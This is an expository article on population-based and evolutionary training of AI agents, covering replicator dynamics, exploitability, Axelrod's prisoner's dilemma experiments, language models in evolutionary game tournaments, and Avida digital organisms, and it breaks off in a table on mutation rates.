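# Population-based and evolutionary training of robust AI agents

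## How selection works on a population, and what robustness means

Population-based training is a family of methods for producing AI agents in which the developer keeps many variants of an agent at once, scores them, and makes the next variants from those that scored well. An agent here is any program that repeatedly observes a situation and acts in it, such as the controller of a walking robot, a program that plays a video game, or a language model that writes and runs code. In terms borrowed from biology, the set of variants is the population, and the score that determines which variants are copied and which are discarded is their fitness.

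One reason to keep a population instead of a single agent is the hope that an agent that has succeeded against varied rivals or in varied conditions will be robust, meaning that it will keep working when something changes. This hope is reasonable but vague, because the change could be in the weather, the opponent, the partner, the agent's own body or the settings of the training run, and an agent can cope with one of these changes but fail when faced with another.

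### The loop

The procedure scores every member of the population, copies the better ones, varies the copies, and repeats. Selection is the copying step, in which members with higher fitness leave more copies. Variation comes from mutation, which changes one parent at random, or from crossover, which combines parts of two parents. Genetic algorithms, the classic form of the method, use both.

*The Fundamentals of Neuroevolution*, a chapter of a 2025 textbook by Sebastian Risi, Yujin Tang, David Ha and Risto Miikkulainen, gives a typical example. The population is 100 sets of weights, the numbers that determine what a neural network computes. The algorithm keeps the best 20 sets and replaces the other 80 with altered copies of those 20. A gentler version first sorts the 100 into five groups of similar networks and keeps the best four from each. This also leaves 20 parents, but it gives an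 unusual design time to improve before it has to compete with the current leaders.

Selection is only as reliable as the scores it uses, and those depend partly on luck. The same chapter describes a simulated two-legged walker that crosses randomly generated terrain. If each walker is scored on a single trial, a weak one may get easy terrain and pass on its weaknesses, while a good one may be eliminated because it got hard terrain. When fitness was the average of 16 trials, the final walker averaged above 300 over 100 new trials, the threshold for solving the task. Without averaging, the best walker reached only about 220 to 230. Averaging required sixteen times as much simulation for each score.

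### The replicator equation

Suppose a population of 100 contains ten members of variant A, with fitness 1.2, and ninety of variant B, with fitness 1.0, where fitness means the average number of copies that a member leaves in the next generation. The ten leave 12 copies and the ninety leave 90. A now has 12 places out of 102, so its share has risen from 10% to 11.8%. In general:

new share = old share × fitness ÷ mean fitness

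The mean fitness in the example is 0.1 × 1.2 + 0.9 × 1.0 = 1.02, and 10% × 1.2 ÷ 1.02 gives the same 11.8%. This is the discrete replicator equation. Harper (2009), in *The Replicator Equation as an Inference Dynamic*, gives it in this form for any number of variants, and Falniowski and Mertikopoulos (2024), in *On the discrete-time origins of the replicator dynamics*, derive it in the same way from counts of offspring. Applied again and again, it gives:

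| Generation | Share of A | Mean fitness |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.0% | 1.020 |
| 1 | 11.8% | 1.024 |
| 2 | 13.8% | 1.028 |
| 5 | 21.7% | 1.043 |
| 10 | 40.8% | 1.082 |
| 20 | 81.0% | 1.162 |
| 30 | 96.3% | 1.193 |

The ratio of A to B grows by a factor of 1.2 every generation, so a modest advantage takes A from a tenth of the population to a majority in 13 generations. Mean fitness rises toward 1.2 and levels off. The equation only changes the proportions of variants already in the population, so anything better than A has to come from mutation or crossover. Many algorithms used in practice select more strongly than this equation does. If a rule keeps the best 20 of 100, the variant ranked 21st is removed at once, even if it is almost as fit as the 20th.

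The two fitness values in the table are fixed, but in Harper's statement of the equation each variant's fitness may depend on the make-up of the whole population. This dependence matters a great deal when the members play against each other.

### Learning within a lifetime, and what selection can act on

Most agents in this field learn individually through reinforcement learning, in addition to undergoing selection. Such an agent has a policy, a rule (usually a neural network) for choosing actions based on what it observes. Over many thousands of attempts, the agent tries actions, receives numerical rewards, and adjusts its policy to make actions that led to more reward more likely and others less likely.

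The textbook section *Evolutionary Algorithms* gives the example of an agent that moves left from some position and ends up worse off. A reinforcement learner can learn from that one step that moving left there is bad. An evolutionary algorithm evaluates the policy as a whole after the run ends, so the bad move disappears only indirectly, as policies that contain it are eliminated. This wastes experience. But a method that needs only the final score copes easily with tasks where reward arrives late or rarely, as Zheng, Cheng and Tan (2025) point out in *EvoRL*. They add that evolutionary methods used alone typically perform worse than the best reinforcement learning, and many systems therefore combine the two, with learning within each lifetime and selection between lifetimes.

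Systems differ in what selection copies and varies. Selection can act on the network's weights or on hyperparameters, the settings of a training process that training does not itself adjust. One example is the learning rate, which controls how far each experience moves the policy. Zheng and colleagues also list work that evolves the reward function. Even more can vary in agents built on language models. *A Survey of Self-Evolving Agents* (Gao, Geng and colleagues, 2025) lists prompts, memory, tools and overall architecture among the changeable parts, along with the model.

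The members may also be programs. *Code-Space Response Oracles* (Hennes, Li and colleagues, 2026), from Google DeepMind, has a language model write game-playing policies as commented Python code. One version used AlphaEvolve, an evolutionary system that mutates programs by having a language model rewrite them, and favours higher-scoring programs as parents. Finally, selection can act on the opponents. In co-evolution, the fitness of one population depends on the current members of another, or the members of a single population set each other's fitness, so the standard for "better" changes as the members change.

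### Rock-paper-scissors

The smallest game that shows the trouble is rock-paper-scissors. With one point for a win and minus one for a loss, the player who picks the row receives:

| | Rock | Paper | Scissors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rock | 0 | −1 | 1 |
| Paper | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| Scissors | −1 | 1 | 0 |

Rock-paper-scissors is zero-sum, so whatever one player gains, the other loses. A best response is the policy that scores highest against a given opponent or mixture of opponents. For example, paper is the best response to a player who always plays rock. If a player instead chooses each move at random with probability one third, every move against this even mixture wins, loses and ties equally often, so every policy averages zero. When both players use the even mixture, neither gains by changing alone. This is a Nash equilibrium, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Evolutionary Game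 Theory* (2002) describes as a mutual best response.

Self-play means training an agent against itself or its own earlier versions. In the simplest kind, which *InnateCoder* (2025) calls iterated best response, the agent learns to beat only its latest version. In rock-paper-scissors, an agent that starts with rock switches to paper, then scissors, then rock again. This is called cycling, because each new policy beats the one before it but the agent repeats the same strategies without overall progress.

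A whole population can cycle as well. Let each player's fitness be 2 plus its average payoff against the current population (the 2 keeps fitness positive), and start with 50% rock, 25% paper and 25% scissors. Under the replicator equation, paper overtakes rock in generation 4 and peaks at 56% in generation 8. Scissors peaks at 63% in generation 16, and rock at 73% in generation 25. The swings must widen because the factors that multiply the three shares in each generation average exactly 1, and unequal positive numbers with an average of 1 have a product below 1. So the product of the three shares, which is largest at the even mixture, falls every generation. Mean fitness stays at exactly 2, since every win in the population is another player's loss, so it gives no information about progress, unlike in the example with A and B, where a rising mean was a sign of progress.

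If everyone plays the even mixture in rock-paper-scissors and a mutant that always plays rock appears, the mutant earns the same average as everybody else, so selection does not remove it. For this reason, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy classes the even mixture as a Nash equilibrium that is not evolutionarily stable. Whether a population settles at equilibrium can also depend on the size of the update steps. Falniowski and Mertikopoulos studied a two-option congestion game, which has no rock-paper-scissors cycle, under three update rules that all approach the same equation when the steps are very small. With large steps, the rule based on offspring still settled at equilibrium, while the other two could become chaotic.

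A standard remedy for cycling is to train each new policy against past opponents as well as current ones. In fictitious play, each new policy is a best response to a mixture of all the earlier ones. In rock-paper-scissors, for example, an equal mixture of the three moves can't be exploited. League training, used for StarCraft, builds on the same idea.

### Exploitability

Exploitability puts a number on the weakness of a policy. It is the amount the policy loses, compared with equilibrium play, against the opponent that is worst for it:

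exploitability of π = v − (lowest value of u(π, π′) over all opponents π′)

Here π is the policy, u(π, π′) is its average payoff against opponent π′, and v is the payoff at equilibrium, which in rock-paper-scissors is 0. "Always rock" does worst against "always paper", where its payoff is −1, so its exploitability is 0 − (−1) = 1 point per round, the largest value possible. The even mixture averages 0 against every opponent, so its exploitability is 0. Most policies fall in between. For example, a policy that plays 20% rock, 20% paper and 60% scissors loses to "always rock" by an average of 0.6 − 0.2 = 0.4 points per round.

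For games where one seat has an advantage, Rudolph, Lichtlé and colleagues (2025), in *Reevaluating Policy Gradient Methods for Imperfect-Information Games*, let the worst-case opponent play each seat half of the time and average the result. They used this average to test the common belief that ordinary self-play is hopeless in games with hidden information. Over 7,000 training runs on five such games, including versions of liar's dice and tic-tac-toe, fictitious play and related methods failed to outperform well-tuned general-purpose learners. Those learners limit the size of each update and reward the policy for staying somewhat random, which seems to be enough to reduce the cycling. Storing past opponents is therefore one of several ways to address cycling, at least in games small enough for exact measurement.

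### Average and worst case

Exploitability measures an agent's worst case, while most reported scores are averages, so the two can rank the same agents differently. *Population-based Evaluation in Repeated Rock-Paper-Scissors as a Benchmark for Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (Lanctot, Schultz and colleagues, 2023) uses 43 programs from competitions held around 2000, with matches of 1,000 rounds. "Always rock" lost all 1,000 rounds to its worst opponent in the collection. The even mixture, which plays each move with equal probability, averaged 0.00 and lost at most about 9, which is sampling noise around zero. No strategy has a better worst case, but the even mixture gains nothing on average, even against an opponent that always plays rock.

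To win, a program has to predict its opponent, but acting on predictions makes the program itself predictable. One entry, Phasenbott, averaged 232 points per match but lost by 112 to its worst opponent. Another, Shofar, averaged only 152 but never lost by more than 17. Which is better depends on the opponents they face. The trade-off between average score and worst loss is not absolute, since Greenberg, the winner of the second competition, averaged 288 with a worst loss of about 4.

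A measured worst case is only the worst found so far, and even these understate how badly the programs can lose, because they come from a fixed list of opponents. When Lanctot and colleagues trained learning algorithms specifically to beat each program, the average worst loss rose from 316 to 420.

Hennes and colleagues tested their evolved code against the same 43 programs. The policies from AlphaEvolve averaged 50.5 points, with a worst loss of 25.2. A simpler procedure, in which the language model revised one losing program at a time, averaged 159.8, with a worst loss of 37.7. They attribute the lower average to evolution optimizing against an equilibrium mixture of strong programs, where there is little to gain from learning to exploit weak ones. That is plausible, and the gap between the averages is large. The gap between the worst losses is well within the variation across the five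 runs, so it is much less certain that evolution reduced the worst loss than that it lowered the average.

An average score can also hide failures in tasks other than games. A walker that scored 320 on 95 terrains and zero on the other five would average 304 and pass the test described earlier, despite failing on one terrain in twenty.

### Five kinds of robustness

Engineers usually take robustness to mean that an agent keeps working when physical conditions change, such as with more wind, less friction or rougher ground. The natural check is a held-out test, which uses conditions that were not used in training or selection.

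Damage or changes to the agent itself pose a different problem. A gait that holds up in any wind may still depend on four working legs, because practice in wind doesn't teach the policy to walk on three. *Robust Gymnasium* (Gu, Shi and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark of more than sixty simulated tasks that includes disturbances to both the environment and the agent. It can alter the wind, lengthen a robot's torso, disable a leg, or corrupt sensor readings and the actions the motors carry out. Gu and colleagues observe that developers tend to design robust policies for only one type of disruption. In their experiments, existing algorithms often did badly on the harder tasks even when only one part of the system was disturbed.

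Unlike new weather, new opponents may be looking for an agent's weaknesses. Lanctot and colleagues trained a reinforcement learner against 33 of their 43 programs and tested it on the remaining ten, repeating this with 50 different splits. It averaged 120 to 130 points against the unfamiliar programs, compared with 220 for a learner trained and tested on all 43, so roughly half of the skill carried over. Liu, Jia and colleagues (2021) explain why varied opponents are useful in *Unifying Behavioral and Response Diversity for Open-ended Learning in Zero-sum Games*. When strategies beat each other in a circle, results against one type of opponent cannot show how strong a player is, but a diverse set of opponents exposes its weaknesses one after another.

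Playing well with unfamiliar partners is a different problem from playing well against unfamiliar opponents. Suppose two drivers each get one point if they keep to the same side of the road and nothing otherwise. Both keeping left is a Nash equilibrium, and so is both keeping right. Two agents that train together will settle on one side and score perfectly. If one of them is then paired with an agent from a training run that settled on the other side, both score zero, even though each is doing what worked in its own training. An equilibrium strategy in a cooperative game is useful only with a partner who plays the matching strategy, whereas the even mixture in rock-paper-scissors protects its player against any opponent. Low exploitability in competitive games therefore doesn't ensure that an agent will coordinate with an unfamiliar partner.

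The last kind of robustness is a property of the training process, not the agent. A process has it if it produces a good agent under many settings, including poorly chosen ones. Lanctot and colleagues saw a process without it when they gave their learners a memory of 100 or 1,000 past moves. Under many settings, the combined score (average return minus worst loss) fell to about −1,600, roughly the score of "always rock", and never recovered. Rudolph and colleagues suspect that bad settings also explain why general-purpose learners had such a poor reputation in games with hidden information, and they tried 350 configurations to test this. However, a reliable process does not guarantee a robust agent. A process that produced "always rock" under every setting would be perfectly reliable, but any opponent who noticed the pattern would beat the agent every round.

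## Strategies evolved for the repeated prisoner's dilemma

In rock-paper-scissors, one player's gain is the other's loss. In the prisoner's dilemma both players can do well together, but each can do better still by betraying the other. The two choose at the same moment whether to cooperate or defect. With the usual payoffs, the player who picks the row receives:

| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
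|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 3 | 0 |
| Defect | 5 | 1 |

Defecting earns a player 5 points instead of 3 against a cooperator, and 1 instead of 0 against a defector, so it scores higher whatever the other player does. In a single round, two players who both reason this way get 1 point each, when they could have had 3 each by cooperating. Repeating the game can change the outcome, because each player can reward or punish the other's earlier moves. A strategy for the repeated game is a rule that chooses each move from the history of play.

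### Axelrod's tournaments

Around 1980 the political scientist Robert Axelrod invited game theorists to submit strategies as computer programs. Axelrod (1987) recounts in *The Evolution of Strategies in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* how 14 entries and a program that moved at random all played one another. The simplest entry, tit-for-tat, earned the highest average score. It cooperates on the first move and then copies the opponent's last move. A second tournament drew 62 entries from people who knew the first result, and tit-for-tat won again.

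Tit-for-tat owed its win in Axelrod's second tournament partly to luck. In *Reviving, reproducing, and revisiting Axelrod's second tournament*, Knight, Campbell and colleagues (2025) got the surviving Fortran code to run and repeated the tournament 25,000 times. Tit-for-tat won 63% of the repetitions, and a program by Otto Borufsen won another 31%. Borufsen's program mostly plays tit-for-tat but has ways of breaking out of mutual retaliation. The two programs averaged 2.878 and 2.861 points per move, respectively. When Knight and colleagues added strategies from later decades, they also found that the original field had been especially favourable to tit-for-tat, and that several little-known entries did well in more varied fields and under noise.

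### The 1987 experiment

Axelrod next asked whether strategies this good could arise without anybody designing them. He used the genetic algorithm of John Holland, a computer scientist at the University of Michigan. Holland's 1975 book *Adaptation in Natural and Artificial Systems* treats evolving species, economies and game-playing programs as adaptive systems that face the same problem. They don't know in advance what will work in their environment, so they have to divide their trials between what has worked so far and untried possibilities that may be better. Holland's algorithm addresses this problem by applying selection, crossover and mutation to a population of strings.

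To use this method, Axelrod had to write each strategy as a string. A round has four possible outcomes, so the last three rounds have 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 possible histories. A list of 64 letters, each C or D, gives a move for every history. Six more letters specify an imaginary history for the opening moves, before three real rounds have been played. That makes 70 genes and 2⁷⁰ possible strings, or about 10²¹, too many to try one by one.

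Axelrod measured each strategy's fitness by its score in games of 151 moves against eight entries from the second tournament. A program's scores against these eight accounted for 98% of the variation in tournament scores, so they represented the whole field well. Each generation had 20 strategies. A strategy with an average score mated once, one that scored a standard deviation above average mated twice, and one that scored a standard deviation below didn't mate. Each pair of parents produced two offspring by crossover, which cuts both strings at the same place and swaps the pieces. Each string averaged one crossover and half a mutation per generation. Axelrod did 40 runs, each starting with random strings and lasting 50 generations.

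In a typical run, the population evolved strategies close to tit-for-tat. The median member of the final population scored about as well as tit-for-tat, and the evolved strategies made the same choice as tit-for-tat 95% of the time. For example, they kept cooperating after three rounds of mutual cooperation and defected in response to an unprovoked defection.

In 11 of the 40 runs the median member did substantially better, with at least 450 points per game to tit-for-tat's 428. These strategies broke the apparent main lesson of the tournaments, which was never to defect first. They defected on the opening move and sometimes on the second, used the response to identify the opponent, and then exploited the one representative that allowed it. They established mutual cooperation with most of the others despite the early defections. No entry in the tournament had managed this. Axelrod nevertheless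 doubted that these strategies were robust, since they fitted one fixed set of eight opponents. If the opponents had been evolving too, the exploitable one would have become rarer and the advantage would have shrunk.

Another 40 runs gave each offspring a single parent, without crossover, and only five beat tit-for-tat by the same margin. Axelrod took this as evidence that crossover helps the search. The evidence is rather weak, because the difference between 11 successful runs with crossover and five without only just reaches the 5% significance level in a one-tailed test.

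### The schema theorem

Holland had a mathematical reason for expecting crossover to help. A schema is a template that fixes some genes and leaves the others open, such as "C after three mutual cooperations, D after three mutual defections, anything elsewhere". Every string matches a huge number of schemas, so each game it plays provides a little evidence about all of them. The schema theorem puts a lower limit on how many members of the next generation will match a given schema, on average, if strings reproduce in proportion to their fitness:

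expected number next generation ≥ m × (f ÷ F) × (1 − c × d ÷ (L − 1)) × (1 − μ)ᵏ

Here m is the number of members that match the schema now, f is their average fitness and F is the average fitness of the population. The first part alone is the replicator equation applied to schemas. The other two factors account for damage to the schema. The second factor is the chance that no crossover cut falls inside the schema, where L is the length of the string, d is the distance between the schema's outermost fixed genes, and c is the probability of crossover. The third is the chance that mutation, at a rate of μ per gene, leaves all k fixed genes unchanged.

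With strings of 70 genes, one crossover per string and an average of half a mutation per string, μ is 1/140. If 5 of the 20 members match a schema with three fixed genes, the outermost ten places apart, and these five average 2.4 points per move against the population's 2.0, selection alone would raise their expected number from 5 to 6. The crossover factor is 1 − 10/69 = 0.855 and the mutation factor is (139/140)³ = 0.979, so the lower limit on the expected number is 5.02. If the outermost genes were 30 places apart, the limit would be only 3.3, although the schema would be just as useful. Holland concluded that short schemas of above-average fitness spread, and that crossover then assembles them into good complete strings.

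Critics accept the inequality but dispute that conclusion. The theorem covers only one generation. Its f is the average fitness of the members that currently match the schema. In the next generation, the matching members have different genes elsewhere and, if opponents come from the population, face different opponents. Their average fitness can therefore change, so it is wrong to keep multiplying by 1.2. The inequality also holds for every fitness function, even one that scores strings at random, where no method can do better than guessing, so it can't by itself show that a genetic algorithm finds good solutions. To find them, the algorithm needs good short schemas to combine into good long ones, and whether they do depends on the problem.

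In Axelrod's own runs, a part that worked well in some strategies could lead evolution away from the best ones. Opening with cooperation works well for a strategy that reciprocates, so it can spread as the theorem allows. But the best strategies he found opened with defection. A population of reciprocators couldn't easily evolve this opening, because defecting first lowers a strategy's score until it can also make use of the opponent's reply. Axelrod described such populations as trapped at a local maximum, where every small change lowers the score.

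In the early 1990s, Holland himself helped test the idea. He, Melanie Mitchell and Stephanie Forrest designed a problem that should have suited crossover perfectly, made of separate blocks of bits that each added to the score once complete. A program that worked on a single string, flipping one random bit at a time and keeping any change that didn't lower the score, solved the problem about ten times faster than the genetic algorithm. One cause was hitchhiking, in which wrong bits spread through the population because they are on the same string as a good block.

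### What evolutionary stability requires

In ten further runs, Axelrod removed the eight fixed opponents and had the members of the population play each other. Cooperation fell at first, because few members of a random population respond to what the other player does, and defecting is the best strategy against a player who doesn't respond. After ten or twenty generations, cooperation and average scores rose because some members had begun to reciprocate and did well with one another.

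So few reciprocators are enough because they gain far more from each other than they lose to defectors. Over 151 rounds, two tit-for-tat players earn 453 points each, and two players who always defect earn 151 each. When the two types meet, the defector gets 5 points once and then 1 per round, totaling 155, and tit-for-tat gets 150. One tit-for-tat player among 19 defectors earns slightly less than they do. With two among 18 defectors, each tit-for-tat player averages 166 points per game and each defector 151.

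A strategy is evolutionarily stable if a population that plays it will eliminate any rare mutant. The definition, which comes from the biologist John Maynard Smith, has two parts. Write u(p, q) for what strategy p earns against q. Then p is evolutionarily stable if, for every other strategy q, either

u(p, p) > u(q, p), or u(p, p) = u(q, p) and u(p, q) > u(q, q).

While a mutant is rare, nearly all games are against p, so the first comparison determines whether the mutant spreads. If that comparison is a tie, the few games against mutants decide. Tit-for-tat and constant defection each pass this test against the other. Tit-for-tat scores 453 against itself, while constant defection scores only 155 against it. Constant defection scores 151 against itself, while tit-for-tat scores 150 against it. Which strategy takes over therefore depends on the initial share of each in the population.

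*The evolution of cooperation*, a 1981 paper by Axelrod and the biologist William Hamilton, concludes that cooperation based on reciprocity can resist invasion once it is fully established. This holds against defectors, but tit-for-tat fails the strict test of evolutionary stability because selection does not stop a mutant that always cooperates from spreading by chance. The two strategies earn 3 points per round in every pairing, so neither has an advantage. Once there are enough unconditional cooperators, defectors can invade by exploiting them.

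### Noise and longer memories

The tournament programs carried out their moves perfectly. If a tit-for-tat player defects by mistake against another tit-for-tat player, the other retaliates, and the two take turns defecting until another mistake happens. Meanwhile, they average 2.5 points per round instead of 3. Another mistake can either restore cooperation or lead to mutual defection, and over a very long game with rare mistakes the average falls to 2.25.

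In 1993 Martin Nowak and Karl Sigmund proposed win-stay, lose-shift as a better strategy for games in which players sometimes make mistakes. It repeats its last move after a payoff of 5 or 3 and switches after a 1 or 0. If one of two such players defects by mistake, it gets 5 and keeps defecting, while its partner gets 0 and switches to defection. Both then get 1, both switch, and cooperation resumes. The strategy also exploits unconditional cooperators, the mutants that undermine tit-for-tat, because it keeps defecting against them after one accidental defection. In Nowak and Sigmund's long simulations of mutation and selection, strategies of this type often took over, but they need a reasonably cooperative population first. Against a constant defector, win-stay, lose-shift alternates between cooperation and defection and averages only 0.5 points per round, while tit-for-tat gets almost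 1.

In Kristian Lindgren's 1991 model, the length of a strategy's memory could evolve. The model began with 1,000 players that responded only to the opponent's last move, and players made occasional mistakes. Besides ordinary mutations, a gene string could double in length, which lengthened the player's memory without at first changing its behaviour. Later mutations in the extra genes could then change how the player behaved. Long stable periods alternated with sudden turnovers as players with longer memories displaced the incumbents. One successful strategy with a memory of four moves responded to a defection with two rounds of mutual defection before returning to cooperation.

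With these payoffs, a second round of punishment makes defection earn less than cooperation. Against win-stay, lose-shift, which punishes for one round, a deliberate defection earns 5 and then 1, the same total as two rounds of cooperation. With two rounds of punishment, the defector earns 5 + 1 + 1 = 7 over three rounds, while cooperation would earn 9. Punishment still has to stop at some point, or a single mistake would end cooperation for the rest of the game. *Evolving Personalities in Chaos* (2026) reports the same pressure to forgive in a model with 18 genes per strategy, where random shocks to the environment selected for more forgiving play.

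### Extortion and generosity

In 2012 William Press and Freeman Dyson found strategies that seemed to make evolution irrelevant. A zero-determinant strategy looks only at the last round, and it chooses its probabilities of cooperating so that the two players' long-run scores obey a fixed linear relation, whatever the opponent does. Suppose a player cooperates with probability 11/13 after mutual cooperation, 1/2 after cooperating alone, 7/26 after defecting alone, and 0 after mutual defection. Then, in the long run,

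own score − 1 = 3 × (opponent's score − 1).

Press and Dyson called this extortion. An opponent who always cooperates earns 1.91 points per round, while the extortioner earns 3.73. The opponent gains by cooperating more, but the extortioner gains three times as much.

But extortioners do worse as they become more common in an evolving population. When two of them meet, each enforces the relation on the other, and the only score that satisfies both is 1, the payoff for mutual defection.

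Stewart and Plotkin (2013), in *From extortion to generosity, evolution in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, worked out which zero-determinant strategies last in a finite population. Because chance matters in such a population, they replaced evolutionary stability with a weaker requirement, robustness. A resident strategy is robust if no mutant has a better chance of taking over than a mutant that is neither better nor worse than the residents, which is 1/N in a population of N. When selection is weak, only generous zero-determinant strategies are robust. These cooperate fully with each other, and if the opponent defects, the generous player loses more than the opponent does. To be robust, though, a generous strategy must also ensure that for every point it falls short of the payoff for full cooperation, the opponent falls short by at least (N + 1)/(2N − 1) points, which is 0.51 in a population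 of 100.

The simulation results matched the algebra. A thousand populations that started with extortion evolved toward generosity. When mutants could be any strategy that depends only on the previous round, populations spent more than 100 times as long near the robust generous strategies as expected by chance. Win-stay, lose-shift was not robust, and Stewart and Plotkin found a strategy that can replace it, although selection still favoured strategies close to it. Their result doesn't contradict Nowak and Sigmund's, because they used a finite population and different payoffs.

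Extortion can still prosper in some circumstances. It does better in very small populations, and *The Evolution of Extortion in Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma Games* (2012) finds that extortion can help cooperation get started, even though extortion itself doesn't last. If the two players come from separate populations, such as hosts and the microbes inside them, extortion can persist in whichever population evolves more slowly.

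### Trying every small program

All these results depend on which rivals are present, and those rivals were chosen by people or produced by random mutation. *Games between Programs* (Wolfram, 2026) instead enumerates every program of a given size. The programs are finite state machines, in which each state specifies a move and the opponent's move determines the next state. Tit-for-tat needs two states, one for cooperating and one for defecting.

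Grim trigger, which cooperates until the opponent's first defection and then defects forever, has the highest average score against all 22 distinct machines with up to two states. Tit-for-tat ranks far lower, probably because many small machines hardly respond to their opponent. For example, one machine alternates between cooperation and defection whatever its opponent does. With the payoffs above, tit-for-tat is always one step behind it and averages 2.5 points, while grim trigger soon defects every time and averages 3. Returning to cooperation gains nothing against a machine that can't respond to it. Grim trigger takes the lead only after 13 rounds, so the ranking also depends on game length.

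An exhaustive search can establish that no two-state machine does better against this field, whereas Axelrod's 40 runs could only show that better strategies than tit-for-tat existed. Wolfram considers the tournaments unscientific because they tested only what people happened to submit. But giving every small machine equal weight is also a choice of opponents, and it is an odd choice for predicting evolution because selection would soon remove most of these machines. Enumeration also quickly becomes impractical, as there are already 956 distinct machines with three states.

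Wolfram evolved larger machines by making one random change at a time and keeping it if the score did not fall. In a simpler game, where one player wins if the moves match and the other if they differ, a ten-state machine evolved until it beat all 22 small machines with the top score of +1. Against the 956 three-state machines, which had played no part in selection, it averaged 0.60. Different parts of the machine handled different opponents, and it had no part for some of the new ones. Wolfram's held-out test measured the specialization that Axelrod had only suspected in his 11 best runs.

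### Language models as players

Language models can play these games from a written description of the rules. Payne and Alloui-Cros (2025), in *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models*, entered models from OpenAI and Google in evolutionary tournaments against ten classic strategies, including tit-for-tat and grim trigger. Most tournaments began with two copies of each of the 12 players and lasted five phases. After each phase, the researchers multiplied a player's number of copies by the square of its score relative to the average, then rounded. Selection changed only how many copies of each player there were, so the models stayed the same and no new strategies appeared.

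The chance that a match would end after each round varied. If there is a further round with probability w, two tit-for-tat players expect 3/(1 − w) points each, and a constant defector expects 5 + w/(1 − w) against tit-for-tat. Tit-for-tat therefore does at least as well as constant defection against a tit-for-tat player if w is at least 1/2. A 10% chance of ending makes w 0.9, which meets this condition, while a 75% chance makes w only 0.25, which does not.

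Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash and OpenAI's GPT-4o mini received the same payoffs and the same instruction to maximize their score, but they reacted in opposite ways to a higher chance of the match ending. At a 10% chance, Gemini cooperated in 85% of its moves and GPT-4o mini in 88%. Gemini stayed at two copies and GPT-4o mini grew from two to three, while a program that inferred its opponent's strategy by Bayes' theorem grew to seven. At 75%, Gemini's cooperation fell to 2% and GPT-4o mini's rose to 96%. Gemini ended with 16 of the 24 places, and GPT-4o mini died out by the third phase.

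At 25%, the population with these two models didn't change over five phases, which Payne and Alloui-Cros interpret as a balance between cooperative and exploitative strategies. Their rounding rule could also explain this. A player with two copies gains a third only if it scores about 12% above the average, so smaller advantages don't change the number of copies. They also ran each tournament only once, so a difference of one copy at 10% is weak evidence. The collapse at 75% is more convincing because it is large and agrees with the theory.

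In other experiments, language models wrote the strategies. *Evolutionary Dynamics of Cooperation in Next-Generation LLM Agent Systems* (2026) tested newer models' strategies for the repeated prisoner's dilemma in a Moran process, in which one member of the population at a time reproduces and its copy replaces another. In populations of 12, the models' bias toward cooperation persisted. The paper contrasts this with a study of hundreds of agents that learned from one another, in which newer models made outcomes worse for the group. It is not yet known whether population size or the form of selection explains the difference.

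*Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents* (Vallinder and Hughes, 2024) uses a related game in which cooperation depends on reputation. Twelve agents start with 10 units each. In every round, half of them decide how much to give to a partner, who receives double the amount. No two agents meet twice, so a donor can't expect the recipient to give anything back, but it can see how the recipient recently treated another agent. After 12 rounds, the richer half survives. Six new agents then read the survivors' strategies and write their own. The process runs for ten generations.

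Vallinder and Hughes ran this experiment five times with each of three models, all since replaced by newer ones. Resources grew over the generations with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but not reliably with Gemini 1.5 Flash, and they declined slightly in every run with GPT-4o. Claude succeeded in only three of its five runs. In those three, the first generation gave away 50 to 54% of its resources on average, compared with 44% and 47% in the two failures. Vallinder and Hughes suspect that cooperation can't develop below some threshold of initial generosity, though five runs are limited evidence for this. The option to spend resources on punishing others helped Claude, which used it in 0.06% of encounters, and hurt Gemini, which used it in 14%.

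Vallinder and Hughes point out that Claude's growing generosity may come from how the model rewrites strategies rather than from selection. New Claude agents were often more generous than the survivors whose advice they had read, while new GPT-4o agents were often less generous. If a model tends to shift strategies in one direction when rewriting them, the population will drift that way even if survival is random.

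Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market*, measured this kind of drift in a different task. Populations of 20 Claude Sonnet 4.6 agents solved arithmetic problems for 25 rounds. The agents differed only in their instructions, which the same model rewrote for each new agent. When wrong answers could bankrupt an agent, average accuracy rose from 37% to 94%. When Pilgrim and colleagues instead removed and copied agents at random, accuracy rose from 38% to 67%. The second rise was not statistically significant with ten runs per condition, but if it is real, rewriting alone produced about half of the improvement.

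## Digital organisms and networks that tolerate changes to their own code

In the prisoner's dilemma, noise changes only a player's move, whereas mutation changes the rule that chooses the move. When mutations are frequent, a high score is not enough for a member of a population to last, because its offspring must still work after random changes.

Avida makes this easy to study. Ofria, Adami and colleagues describe it in *Evolution of Differentiated Expression Patterns in Digital Organisms* as software that implements Darwinian evolution on populations of self-replicating programs. Each program, or digital organism, occupies a cell on a grid and runs on its own simulated processor. Using its own instructions, it copies itself into fresh memory one instruction at a time, then splits off the finished copy, which takes over another cell and replaces whatever was there. Occasionally a mutation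 occurs, when the copying step writes a random instruction instead of the right one. Unlike Axelrod's experiment, Avida needs no separate score, because a program that copies itself faster fills more of the grid.

### Survival of the flattest

Wilke, Wang, Ofria and colleagues (2001) used digital organisms to test whether the fastest-copying program always wins. In *Evolution of digital organisms at high mutation rates*, they started two populations from each of 40 ancestors and kept conditions identical, except that one population had four times the mutation rate of the other. In 12 of the 40 pairs, the most common program in the low-mutation population evolved to copy itself more than 1.5 times as fast as its counterpart in the high-mutation population.

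Wilke and colleagues then had the two programs in each of these 12 pairs compete at a range of mutation rates. In every pair, the slower program began to win once the mutation rate was high enough. These pairs had the largest speed differences, which makes the result more convincing.

The name "survival of the flattest" comes from picturing fitness as a landscape, in which similar programs lie close together and height is the rate of copying. The fast program sits on a high, narrow peak, so most mutations sharply reduce its offspring's copying rate. The slow program sits on a lower but broader peak, where many mutated offspring still work.

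A simple model reproduces the switch. Suppose a program makes w copies of itself per generation, each copy carries U new mutations on average, and a share d of mutations is lethal while the rest have no effect. If mutations strike independently, the number of lethal ones in a copy follows a Poisson distribution with mean U × d, so the chance that a copy has none is exp(−U × d). The surviving copies have the same w and d as their parent, so the same factor applies in every generation:

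long-run growth = w × exp(−U × d)

Let the fast program have w = 1.5 and d = 0.9, and the slow one w = 1.0 and d = 0.4.

| Mutations per copy (U) | Growth of fast program | Growth of slow program |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.50 | 1.00 |
| 0.25 | 1.20 | 0.90 |
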